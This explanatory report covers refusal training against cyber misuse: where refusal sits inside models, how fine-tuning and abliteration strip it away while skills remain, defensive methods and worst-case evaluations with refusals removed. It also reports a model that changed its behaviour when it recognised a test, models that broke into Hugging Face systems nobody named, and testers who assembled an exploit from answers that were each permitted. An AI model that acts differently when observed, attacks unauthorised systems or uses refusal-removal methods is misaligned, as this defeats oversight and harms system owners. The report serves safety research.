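# What refusal training does against cyber misuse, and what happens without it

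## What refusal training is and which other safeguards surround it

Refusal training teaches an AI model to decline harmful requests, such as a request for ransomware, which is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The models concerned are large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which can now write and run programs as well as hold a conversation. Developers train refusals in many fields, from weapons to self-harm. Cybersecurity is a difficult one because defenders need much of the same help that attackers would ask for. Companies that offer a model over the internet usually combine refusal training with filters, monitoring and checks on customers, so "a model without safeguards" can mean several different things.

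### How a model learns to refuse

A model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing and code. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the collection for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 included public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. Developers don't need to add lessons on hacking for a model to learn about it, because public text already includes source code, catalogues of known flaws and write-ups of past break-ins. A model that learns to write software from this material also learns a lot about how software fails.

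A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training. They first train it on instructions paired with good answers, then have it produce its own answers and reward the better ones.

Models learn to refuse through the same training methods as other behaviour, but with different examples. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from an association of leading AI developers, describes two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate prepared examples, some of which explain a defensive idea while others decline to build an exploit (code that turns a flaw into unauthorised access or control). Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model according to scores on its own answers. The scores can come from people, such as security specialists comparing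 two replies to an ambiguous question about attacking databases, or from another AI model that checks replies against written principles.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026) describes a close relative of this: fine-tuning on examples in which the model reasons about the company's refusal policy, then reinforcement learning on harmful and harmless queries together. The harmless ones matter. A model that earned rewards only for refusing would have no reason to answer anything, and xAI wants refusals where the intent to break the law is clear, without refusals of merely sensitive questions.

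Refusals can also be partial. Some developers now train models to give "safe completions", which answer the harmless part of a question and withhold the operational detail. Counting only flat refusals can miss this effect of the training.

### Capability and propensity

Refusal training works on a model's propensity, which is what it tends to do, rather than its capability, which is what it can do when it tries. The Frontier Model Forum writes that safety training methods "modify surface-level behaviors without altering underlying model capabilities", and that further fine-tuning can undo them. Methods for removing dangerous knowledge from a model altogether remain largely experimental in this field. A model may therefore refuse to write an exploit that it is able to write, or agree and produce code that does not run.

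Findings about what models can do go out of date quickly. In July 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 system card* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits but could not carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks on hardened targets. By 10 August OpenAI had delayed its next model, Astra, after the model reached critical hacking abilities in safety testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

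Propensity is harder to measure because it varies with the wording of a request, the setting, and whether the model recognises a test. In Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internal state connected awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the model made in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the 43% figure and criticises Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of which way this awareness pushes behaviour, or how far. Any refusal rate measured in a laboratory therefore needs a correction of unknown size for the effect of testing.

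Even if a model refused attacks with perfect consistency, its developer would still have to define what counts as an attack. A defender trying to patch a flaw and an attacker trying to exploit it read the same code and run the same tests to find it. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) acknowledges that the two sides often rely on the same knowledge and techniques, and that no system can guarantee to prevent misuse without severely affecting defensive work.

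Developers rely on proxies for whether a user is defending or attacking. Anthropic lets every user of Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities but blocks the same search in compiled binaries, the machine-readable form in which companies usually ship commercial software. The reasoning is that defenders tend to have the source code and attackers tend not to. Anthropic acknowledges that some people have innocent reasons to examine a binary. The rule will block some of these people, and it will also allow some attackers who have the source code.

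### The layers

Refusal training changes the model's weights, the numerical parameters set during training. So does other safety training, including training for honesty and for staying within the limits of a task. In security work, a developer may want this other training without the refusal training, so that the model agrees to attack a practice system but leaves every other system alone.

Another safeguard is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the operator places before a conversation. It can have a large effect without changing the model's weights. xAI's *Grok 4 model card* (2025) reports that when xAI put its refusal policy in the system prompt, the model reasoned explicitly over the policy and refused far more harmful requests. Anthropic's figures cover harmful requests of all kinds, not only cyber. Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to 94.67% of them through the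 bare programming interface and 99.53% on the consumer website, where a system prompt carries safety instructions, so failures fell from about 53 per thousand to about 5. The model refused slightly more harmless requests on the website, 0.34% compared with none through the interface.

Classifiers are separate models that read requests or outputs and block those they classify as dangerous. Anthropic's cyber safeguard works in two steps. First, a probe, a small detector that reads the main model's internal activity, screens all traffic and passes on whatever looks related to cybersecurity. A larger trained classifier then examines that traffic, and the two results together determine whether to block it. When traffic is blocked, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers in place of Fable 5.1 on most interfaces. But dual use is a problem for classifiers too. The Frontier Model Forum notes that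 malicious intent in cybersecurity is very difficult to detect from content, and that good screening often has to consider who is asking and what the target is.

Monitoring checks for patterns across many requests. The Forum's example is a user who sends a large number of queries in an hour about increasingly specific exploit techniques, none of which would trigger a filter by itself. Human reviewers are slow, and an honest researcher's queries can look much the same.

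Account checks establish who the user is. They matter most in trusted access, where vetted security workers get a model with fewer refusals. For Daybreak, its trusted access programme, OpenAI combines identity verification with legal attestations and limits on approved uses (OpenAI, *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). Since September 2026, it has also required individual account holders to use hardware security keys.

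Safeguards outside a model's weights work only if someone runs them. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's classifiers, monitoring or account checks, which leaves only the safeguards trained into the model.

### The configurations that the evidence compares

Evidence about refusal training comes from models with different layers missing, and a result for one configuration can be badly misleading about another.

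| Configuration | Trained refusals | Production safeguards | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | Intact | All in place | Claude Fable 5.1; GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Safety-trained model without production safeguards | Intact | Some or all removed | Claude Mythos 5.1 in Anthropic's tests; GPT-5.6 Sol in Daybreak's lower tier, without request screening |
| Reduced-refusal model | Weakened in one field | Varies; account checks usually remain | GPT-5.6-Cyber |
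| Helpful-only model | Absent or greatly reduced | None | Developers' internal test versions |
| Model that never had refusal training | Never present | None, unless an operator adds them | A model straight from pretraining |

Developers' own labels can mislead readers about which safeguards a model has. When Anthropic writes that Mythos 5.1 "has no safeguards", it means production safeguards; the model still has its refusal training. Anthropic tested the model as a coding agent with the product's usual system prompt, giving it 61 malicious requests ten times each. It refused 90.3% of the time. On 61 benign or dual-use requests, it helped 98.4% of the time. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same plan for the newest pair, which share one underlying model, with strong cyber safeguards for the general public and a Mythos version for organisations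 that apply for access.

A "helpful-only" model is a version that follows instructions without refusing harmful ones, which developers use for testing. The term is slightly loose, because Anthropic's card defines it in one place as a version without any safeguards and in another as one with reduced harmlessness training. Some trained reluctance may therefore remain.

A model that never had refusal training is the hardest of the five to find evidence about. The Frontier Model Forum describes three rounds of testing, the first of which developers run before they apply any safety measures. A model in that first round is the closest equivalent in ordinary practice, but it may also lack later training that improves its skills, and so fail for reasons unrelated to refusal.

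OpenAI has run three of the configurations through the same test, which measures how often a model responds to requests for things like exploit chains and ways around a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests as released and 2.0% with the system-level guardrails removed. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version that OpenAI trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%. Removing the guardrails therefore made little difference on these requests, and refusal training accounted for nearly all the refusals. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-5.6-Cyber also had extra training in finding flaws and building exploits, but a test that counts responses should depend more on willingness than on skill.

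Anthropic's results suggest a different balance between the model's own refusals and the classifiers around it. Mythos 5.1 went ahead with the exploit-writing exercises in its capability tests, while the classifiers around Fable 5.1 triggered so consistently on the same exercises that Anthropic treats Fable's cyber performance as nearly identical to that of the older model it falls back on. These results don't rank the two companies, because they used different tasks, and a practice exercise encourages cooperation more than a bald request for an attack tool does. But I would not assume from either company's results that the same layer provides most of the protection in every system.

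### Compliance times success

For a single request, the relation between propensity and capability is simple:

*chance of harmful help = chance of complying × chance of succeeding once the model tries*

In a hypothetical example, a model refuses 95% of requests for a certain kind of attack and succeeds 60% of the time when it tries. The chance that a request yields harmful help is then 0.05 × 0.60, or 3%, compared with 60% if the model never refused.

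A refusal rate is therefore a poor measure of danger, which can grow even while the rate stays constant. According to OpenAI's post on cyber resilience, its models' score on capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% that November. If the models succeeded in real attacks at the same rates (they need not) and the refusal rate stayed at the invented 95%, the chance of harmful help would have risen from about 1.4% to 3.8% in three months. Keeping that chance level would have required a refusal rate of about 98%.

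Users can also ask more than once. If each request has a 3% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of twenty independent tries succeeds is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%.

Real tries are not independent, and assuming that they are can cause errors in either direction. Anthropic's 90.3% average could mean that the model answered each of the 61 malicious requests about one time in ten, in which case twenty repetitions would get most of them answered. It could also mean that the model answered about six of the requests every time and the other 55 never, in which case repeating a request would not help. The same applies to whether an attack succeeds, because a model that lacks the skill for a particular target will still lack it on the twentieth attempt.

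People learn from a refusal and change what they ask. Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome*, a framework for designing cyber refusal policies, points out that malicious users can hide their intent or divide a harmful job into requests that each look harmless. It concludes that safeguards on individual requests are necessary but not sufficient. Anthropic saw a mild version of this when it hired outside testers. One firm, Trajectory Labs, sent Fable 5.1 more than 6,500 requests and got no working end-to-end exploit from it alone. In four sessions, the testers did get one by combining answers that Anthropic's policy permits with the work of a second, less capable model. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well unaided, so the practical gain may have been slight. Even so, a per-request refusal rate would not reflect this, because each answer was acceptable on its own.

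Monitoring helps here because it responds to the number and pattern of tries. In the invented example, an account that the developer closes after three requests has about a 9% chance of at least one success, compared with 46% after twenty. Account checks support monitoring, which can only add up requests that it can trace to one person.

### Three questions inside "predictable"

Predicting a model's assistance with attacks means predicting whether it will comply when someone asks, whether its help will work, and whether it will attack something that nobody asked it to attack.

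The first is about propensity, and refusal rates are evidence of it, subject to the reservations above about tests and repeated tries. Capability tests are evidence on the second. They can overestimate capability because a practice target may be easier than a defended network, or underestimate it because the test team may not have drawn out everything the model can do.

The third question falls outside the multiplication, which starts from a harmful request. The Frontier Model Forum notes that some developers' risk frameworks separate deliberate misuse from unintended hazards caused by a model's own cyber abilities. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, falls in the second category, since the intruders were OpenAI's models. Whether a model refuses malicious users doesn't determine whether it keeps to the systems its user named, so it could refuse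 all of them and still overstep while doing a legitimate job. OpenAI advises Daybreak customers to address this hazard by means other than refusal, such as running security work in isolated environments, specifying which systems the agent may touch and which actions it may take, and reviewing actions that need elevated permissions before they execute.

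## Laboratory studies of how refusal is stored and whether it survives retraining

Refusal training adjusts a model's weights, so further training can weaken or undo it. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, is ordinary commercial practice. For example, a hospital might adapt a model to its own records, or a software company to its own code. Some customers supply examples to a developer's fine-tuning service, and the developer runs the training. Anyone who holds an open-weight model can run the training without the developer.

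Most experiments on this question use models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, a size that university groups can afford to retrain. None of them involved retraining a leading commercial model, so they are better evidence of how refusal works than of how quickly a particular product would lose it.

### Why refusal can disappear while skill remains

As a model processes a request, each of its layers turns the text into lists of thousands of numbers. A "direction" is a pattern of numbers in these lists that rise and fall together. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues reported that refusal in the chat models they studied depended on a single direction. Whether a model refused a request depended largely on how strongly the request activated that direction.

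Later work found that refusal was more complicated than this, but still located it in a small part of the network. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) reviews the findings. One group described refusal as a cone, a bundle of several independent directions with the original one as its axis. Another study found that about 50 attention heads (parts of a layer that carry information between words) governed safety behaviour in Llama models. A third attributed over 90% of the effect to 5% of the neurons, and one from 2026 found that a single neuron could be decisive. These counts come from different models and measurement methods, so they can't be combined into one estimate.

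Programming ability presumably draws on much more of the network than refusal does, since a model acquires it throughout pretraining. A small later change can therefore weaken refusals and leave the ability almost intact. In 2023 Samyak Jain and colleagues wrote that fine-tuning usually adds a "wrapper" over capabilities that remain underneath. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) opens with that description. Because the capabilities remain, a developer can remove a model's refusals to measure its skill, as OpenAI did with its open-weight gpt-oss models.

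Refusal also depends heavily on the first words of an answer. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token affects the next, so an answer that opens with an apology usually goes on to refuse, while one that opens with agreement usually goes on to help. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues call safety training "shallow" alignment when it affects only the first few tokens. Such training can produce very high refusal rates in a test while changing little about the rest of the answer.

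But a model that opens with a refusal may still go on to comply. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, retrained a 7-billion-parameter coding model on harmful examples and then gave it 110 harmful requests. For 32 of these, the model still had a probability above 0.9 of opening with a refusal. In 22 of the 32, the answer began as a refusal and then gave harmful content.

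Tian and colleagues also checked whether retraining had erased the model's internal distinction between harmful and harmless requests. They retrained three models on harmful examples, then fitted simple detectors to the models' internal activity. The detectors separated harmful cybersecurity requests from harmless ones with a score above 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet the models complied with 97% to 98% of the harmful requests in a standard cyber test. The researchers caution that, because they fitted a new detector to each model, the result shows that the information is still present but not whether the original safety mechanism is intact.

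*RefusalGuard* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) found a similar pattern in models' answers. After harmful retraining, two models of 8 and 9 billion parameters refused only a quarter to a third of harmful requests, but their answers still scored 0.87 to 0.89 out of 1 for signs of awareness that the request was harmful. Retraining had mostly broken the link between that awareness and the decision to refuse.

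### Three training methods compared

If refusal is fragile because it is concentrated, teaching it differently might spread it out. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B without safety training. They taught refusal by imitation of good answers, by imitation of answers that first reason about whether the request is safe, and by preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of a better and a worse answer.

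The researchers looked for three properties: refusal should not depend on a few components, adjusting it should not affect the model's general ability, and small, targeted edits should be able to correct its mistakes. No method achieved all three on the models they tested, which they call a trilemma.

The trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones is clearest in Gemma. Before any safety training, it gave harmful answers to 59% of a set of adversarial requests. Imitation training reduced this to 44%, reasoning training to 39% and preference training to 3%. But the preference-trained model also refused 32% of a separate set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, which would frustrate a security team. The reasoning-trained model refused under 1% of them. Reasoning training did less well on this set in the other two models, which refused 24% and 43% of the requests.

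Some of the difference between the methods could come from their training data. The two imitation methods used the same 20,000 prompts, four-fifths of them harmless. Preference training needs pairs of answers, so the researchers used a different set of 11,179 prompts from a safety collection. A model trained mostly on safety material may well refuse more requests of every kind.

How much general ability a model kept depended more on the model than on the method. When the researchers pushed Llama's internal activity towards refusal, its score on a 200-question knowledge test fell from about 30% to between 0% and 4%. Gemma's score hardly changed under the same treatment. Correcting single components failed in both models. It had little effect on Gemma, and Llama began repeating itself. Reasoning spread refusal more gradually through the layers of Llama and Qwen and made some correction possible,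 but reasoning before every answer makes a model more expensive to run.

Part of the trilemma may follow from how its terms are defined. If refusal is spread across a whole network, an edit to one small part should have little effect on it, so the first property makes the third harder to achieve. The measurements are also somewhat noisy. In two runs of the same preference-trained Gemma, 18 of 256 harmless prompts changed from refusal to compliance. The more modest conclusion, that models with similar refusal rates can differ a great deal internally, is well supported. National cybersecurity agencies, including Germany's, recommend this kind of training as a countermeasure to AI-assisted attacks. Nguyen and colleagues warn them against treating it as something a model simply has or lacks.

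### Losing refusal by accident

Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning chat models on harmless data could weaken their safety, and later studies found the same. A company that adapts a model to its own work may therefore unintentionally make it refuse less, and standard tests of the new skill would not reveal the change.

Asif and Amiri offer an explanation in terms of the refusal directions. They followed Llama-3.1-8B through retraining and measured three changes. Harmful requests activated the refusal directions less strongly, and the directions themselves moved away from where they had been. They also measured interference, which is the share of the change in internal activity that falls along the refusal directions:

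*interference = size of the change along the refusal directions ÷ size of the whole change*

A value of 0 would mean that new learning had not involved these directions at all. Interference rose sharply during retraining, and all three measures worsened as the model complied with more harmful requests. Nothing keeps training on a new task away from the refusal directions, so harmless examples could do damage in the same way. But Asif and Amiri's most detailed analysis was of a run that used harmful examples, so the explanation is better supported for deliberate damage than for accidental damage.

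O'Brien and colleagues found that a related safeguard, circuit breaking, can be lost by accident. Circuit breaking scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous material. When they fine-tuned protected models on harmless encyclopaedia text, the protection quickly stopped working.

Retraining on harmful material about one subject can also weaken refusals in another. Tian and colleagues retrained copies of one coding model on different collections of harmful material, then tested each copy on requests for malicious code. The collection of general harmful material weakened refusals of these requests more than either of the two collections about code. A developer that screened customers' training data only for hacking material would miss the general material.

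### Protecting refusal while the model learns something else

RefusalGuard, the method that Asif and Amiri propose, follows directly from their explanation. It locates the refusal directions in the original model and then penalises any change along them while the model learns a new task. Training works by reducing an error score, called the loss, and the method adds a term to it:

*total loss = loss on the new task + weight × squared change along the refusal directions*

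Changes in every other direction carry no penalty, so the model still has room to learn.

Researchers tested RefusalGuard on five models of 2 to 14 billion parameters, which they retrained on only ten harmful examples. Without protection, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B then gave harmful answers to 68% to 75% of the requests in three standard tests. With RefusalGuard, they gave harmful answers to 3% or less. The smallest model, Gemma-2-2B, reached 7% on one of the tests with RefusalGuard.

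With the protection, the two main models scored 6 to 10 percentage points lower in mathematics, general instructions and reasoning than the same models retrained without it. These accuracy figures may be unreliable, because on the mathematics test every method scores higher for exact matches than for correct answers, although an exact match is supposed to be the stricter standard. Ten examples are enough to damage an unprotected model, but using so few is a weak test of how much a protected one can withstand.

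SAFEHOLD, by Tian and colleagues, is aimed at models that write code, and it protects the answer instead of the internal activity. The developer prepares eight harmful requests and one standard refusal before any customer's data arrives. At every step of the customer's training, the method also trains the model on these, through two extra terms:

*total loss = loss on the customer's examples + weight A × drift in the first word + weight B × loss on the full refusal*

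The drift term reduces the difference between the probabilities the model now gives to each possible first token and those the original model gave. The last term trains the model to continue a refusal to its end, because some answers started well and then turned harmful.

The researchers tested five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Before retraining, the probability that a model would open its response to a harmful request with a refusal was between 0.52 and 0.92. Harmful retraining reduced this to between 0.03 and 0.07. With SAFEHOLD in place during the same retraining, it was between 0.34 and 0.77.

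Using both terms together worked better than using either alone. On average across the five models and three tests of malicious coding, models answered 72% of harmful requests with only the drift term, 43% with only the full refusal term, and 23% with both. The table compares the combined result with the two strongest of the five earlier defences that Tian and colleagues tried.

| Average over five models | Harmful coding requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Programming tasks solved |
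|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.0% | 4.3% | 42.0% |
| Harmful retraining, no defence | 95.1% | 59.0% | 38.2% |
| Harmful retraining with LiSA | 47.4% | 10.8% | 34.8% |
| Harmful retraining with Buffer-and-Reinforce | 49.8% | 5.5% | 33.4% |
| Harmful retraining with SAFEHOLD | 23.1% | 2.7% | 48.4% |

On average, the models lost no programming skill, at least on a test of short, self-contained tasks. The first row is more surprising, because the original models answered about half of the harmful coding requests, and after harmful retraining with SAFEHOLD they answered fewer. The method evidently adds refusal training as well as preserving what was there. This fits the finding that protection improved with a second pass through the harmful data, since every harmful example came with more refusals.

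The second row is hard to explain because the models answered 95% of harmful requests but refused 59% of harmless ones. Models that had only lost their refusals should refuse very little. Retraining may have damaged them in some other way, or the AI model that graded the answers may have misread some of them. In either case, the undefended models would be a poor baseline for judging how a defence affects responses to harmless requests. The grader also counted an answer as harmful if it engaged with the request, even if it contained nothing clearly severe, so the 95% does not measure how often the models produced working malware.

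SAFEHOLD is also sensitive to its settings. For one model, halving the weight on the full refusal raised the average share of harmful requests answered from 35% to 70%, and doubling it raised the share to 59%. The middle value worked best for all five models, but it may not suit a much larger one.

Earlier defences have performed poorly, which is a reason to wait for independent tests of both methods. In the SAFEHOLD experiments, models protected by Vaccine, a defence from 2024, answered 94% of harmful coding requests, compared with 95% for models with no defence. Models protected by two other defences answered 73% and 83%. Tian and colleagues ran these rival methods themselves and had an interest in beating them, but other researchers have reached similar conclusions. O'Brien and colleagues cite several papers in which methods meant to resist tampering failed within a few hundred steps of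 retraining, or fewer.

Even if both methods hold up, they apply only when the developer runs the training. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can leave the extra terms out, so protection for these models has to be in the weights before release.

### Building safety into pretraining

In safety pretraining, developers teach caution while the model is first learning language, instead of adding it to a finished model. In 2025, Pratyush Maini and colleagues released versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with different combinations of methods: filtering out unsafe text, rewriting unsafe passages as educational ones, labeling harmful material, and adding conversations in which an assistant refuses.

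Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025), in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, tested whether these versions still refused after abliteration, a form of tampering that takes little compute and no retraining. They gave each model 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts before and after the tampering. The version with every ingredient lost the fewest refusals and still refused most harmful prompts. A version with filtered and rewritten text, but no labels or refusal conversations, refused more harmful prompts than any other version before the tampering but lost many of those refusals afterward.

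Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that training on refusals alone is the most fragile approach and that a combination of approaches is partly robust. But none of the safety-pretraining versions they list used refusals alone, so the claim about fragility depends on the ordinary models they also tested. Those models gave conflicting results, with Llama 3.3 losing a large share of its refusals and Qwen3 losing none. Fifty harmful prompts and one kind of tampering are also limited evidence, and the study measured general skill only by checking that the models still answered harmless prompts.

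The approach did less well against retraining, which is a harder test. O'Brien and colleagues tested models from the same release and found that those trained on filtered data did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. Spreading caution through pretraining seems to make it harder to remove with a single crude change, but not hard to train away.

### Removing the knowledge instead

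Data filtering limits what a model can do, rather than what it tends to do, as refusal training does. It removes dangerous material from the training data, so the model has less to reveal once its refusals are gone.

O'Brien and colleagues ran the largest public test then described in this literature of whether filtering training data holds up against retraining. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on data that excluded documents with terms associated with biological threats. The stricter filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. They saw no loss on tests of general knowledge and reasoning. The filtered models substantially resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. Fine-tuning on harmless text did not bring the knowledge back either.

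Filtering failed instead when the researchers gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer. The model used the passage about as well as an unfiltered one would. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood retraining and supplied passages together. The models were modest by the standards of the day, and the tests used multiple-choice biology questions, which are only an indirect measure of the ability to cause harm.

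Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tested whether a developer could go beyond filtering out an unwanted subject and also train against it during pretraining. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in and models of up to about 1 billion parameters. They trained each model on filtered text and, at regular intervals, took a training step in reverse on some of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting them. They then measured how much medical text each model had to train on before it could predict such text as well as a model trained on unfiltered text.

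In the largest model, undoing data filtering alone took 0.10 million tokens of retraining. Adding the reverse steps raised this to 2.09 million, with very little loss on general text. The advantage grew with model size, from 3 times as many tokens in the smallest model to about 20 times in the largest. Even so, 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining data, and Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that retraining undid every method they tried within their test budget.

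Filtering lasted for hundreds of millions of tokens in one study and 100,000 in the other. The studies differ in subject and model size, but the difference in how they measured recovery probably matters more. A model can learn to predict medical text well by picking up its vocabulary and style, which takes little training, whereas answering a multiple-choice question requires a particular fact. How durable a safeguard looks therefore depends a good deal on what researchers count as recovery. In the *DETER* experiments too, models with the reverse steps remained worse at medical questions than models with only filtering, even after catching up with them at predicting medical text.

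### Filtering and the overlap with ordinary programming

Neither study tested cybersecurity, where there are reasons to expect filtering to work less well. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering suits precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, such as facts about particular pathogens. They think it does not suit propensities, such as a tendency to comply with harmful requests, which a model can pick up from almost anything. Skill at breaking into software fits neither category well. Some of it is precise knowledge, such as the details of a published flaw, but much of the rest is the ability to read code closely and spot errors, which a model picks up as it learns to program.

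A filter strict enough to remove this ability would also have to remove a large amount of useful programming material. The medical experiments offer a rough comparison, since the researchers wanted to remove medical knowledge but keep biology. In the largest model, the reverse steps raised the error by 4.09 on medical questions and 0.59 on biology questions, on Glarou and Jaggi's scale. Filtering alone had raised it by 1.27 and 0.44. The reverse steps were therefore fairly selective, but they did make the model worse at biology, and biology is probably easier to distinguish from medicine than defensive security work is from attack.

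Filtering also works partly because good training data is scarce. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the main obstacle to restoring the missing knowledge would be getting such data, since computing time is cheap by comparison. The biology, chemistry and cybersecurity question sets and texts they used cost more than $200,000 to make. Much of the material on software flaws, by contrast, is already public.

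The weakness with supplied passages also matters more in cybersecurity. A coding agent reads the code and documentation of the system it is working on, and it may be able to search the web, so during the task it would see much of what a filter had removed. A filter could still make a model worse at recalling known exploits, but no document describes a flaw that nobody has found yet, and a model would find one by analysing the code.

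The most direct evidence in favour comes from *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), which studies a related technique called GRAM. GRAM isolates chosen subjects within a model during pretraining so that a developer can offer them to some users and withhold them from others. The researchers trained an 800-million-parameter model on web text, code and scientific papers, with cybersecurity as one of four separate subjects, and they report that GRAM isolated the capabilities in these subjects. Across models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, its results closely matched those of data filtering.

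This suggests that cybersecurity text is distinct enough to separate, even in a model that also learns to program. The result is less informative about attacks, because a model of that size could not carry out a serious one with or without cybersecurity knowledge. Another of the four subjects was Lisp code, which is a closer test of separating one kind of programming from the rest. But Lisp looks different from other languages, while an exploit may be written in the same language as the program it attacks.

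Larger models could make the separation easier. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that in earlier tests, on models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, filtering reduced performance on the unwanted subject more as models grew. Those tests come from *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), in which Rathi and Radford remove individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. They consider dual-use information hard to filter correctly, because developers care about how a model uses that knowledge and a filter can only affect whether the model has it. They still regard filtering as the safer option while safeguards added after pretraining remain so weak.

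Rathi and Radford also find that most of the benefit of filtering comes early in training, so a developer could restore the missing material at a reasonable cost to produce a second model for approved users. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a cheaper option, letting a filtered model consult a restricted library when it works for trusted users. For cybersecurity, either approach would require the public model to be clearly worse at attacks but still good at programming. No published experiment has tested this in a model capable of both.

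## Evaluations that measure a model's cyber ability with refusals removed

Refusals make a model's ability to carry out attacks hard to measure, because most tests score a refused exercise as zero, the same as a failed one. Suppose a model refuses half of a set of hacking exercises and solves 60% of the rest. It scores 30%, but with its refusals removed it would solve about 60% of the full set, if the refused exercises are as hard as the others. Evaluators avoid this problem by testing a helpful-only model, by switching off the classifiers around a released one, or by counting refusals separately from failures.

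A biology test shows how large the effect can be. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss on written questions about biological threats. The released version scored about zero because it refused to answer. After further training that removed its refusals and added to its biology skills, it beat the expert score of about 20%.

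These evaluations estimate how much a model that never refuses could help an attacker with tasks like the ones tested. They don't measure whether the attacker has the skill to use that help, the money to run the model, or a target similar to the one in the test. They can also underestimate the model's ability, since an attacker may find better tools or methods than the evaluators did.

### OpenAI's gpt-oss study

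Before OpenAI released its two gpt-oss models in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues at the company tried to make the larger one as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They did this because they objected to how developers of earlier open-weight models, including Google and Meta, had estimated possible harm. Those developers had reported how often the released model refused unsafe requests, but Wallace and colleagues argued that a determined attacker would not use the released version.

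They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain the model extensively but could not build one like it from scratch. They retrained one version only to remove its refusals, and it then refused close to 0% of unsafe requests. They report that this kind of retraining can preserve a model's scores on general tests, such as one of graduate-level science. This agrees with the laboratory finding that a model can lose its refusals and keep its skill. They also gave a version extra training in hacking.

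For biology, the researchers compared the results with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI o3, a closed model from earlier in 2025. For cybersecurity, they used only o3. OpenAI had judged o3 below "High", the level in its safety policy for models that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm. The researchers tested the ordinary version of o3 because it refused only 0.7% of the cyber tasks.

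The cyber tests included capture-the-flag exercises, up to professional difficulty, and five cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out each step of an attack. Extra hacking training may have raised the score on the professional exercises slightly, but the change was within the margin of error. No version of gpt-oss did better than o3. On the ranges, every model scored 0% unless the researchers gave it hints.

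Removing refusals made no difference to these scores because the released model had never refused the cyber tests, which are practice exercises and don't look like crimes. The study is good evidence that an attacker could remove gpt-oss's refusals with little loss of ability, but it contains almost no information about how much hacking skill those refusals had masked.

The model failed mostly because it managed its time badly, made mistakes with its tools, and gave up on promising approaches too early. These weaknesses have little to do with hacking, and developers are trying to fix them for ordinary commercial reasons, so the low cyber scores they caused were unlikely to last.

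Wallace and colleagues also estimated that the model would need about 367 attempts at each professional exercise to solve 75% of them at least once. They thought a well-funded attacker searching open-source code in private could feasibly make that many attempts, but that the number would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

"Worst case" here means the worst that OpenAI could produce with its own methods at the time. The hacking exercises used for training included no previously unknown flaws in real software, and the model had only simple tools. The researchers acknowledge both limits. Their results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

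### METR's review of the method

OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to examine the method: METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models; SecureBio, a biosecurity group; and the researcher Daniel Kang. They made 22 recommendations, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). METR made 17 of these and classified six as high-urgency. OpenAI had limited the reviewers to improvements it could make within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

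One of the six concerned refusals that look like failures. METR wanted OpenAI to report refusal rates before and after the retraining, and to state which failures came from refusal and which from lack of ability. OpenAI responded by publishing results for the version with only its refusals removed. METR also wanted clearer assumptions about the attacker, evidence on whether more computing at test time would help, and better biology tests, since biology was where o3 had come closest to the "High" level.

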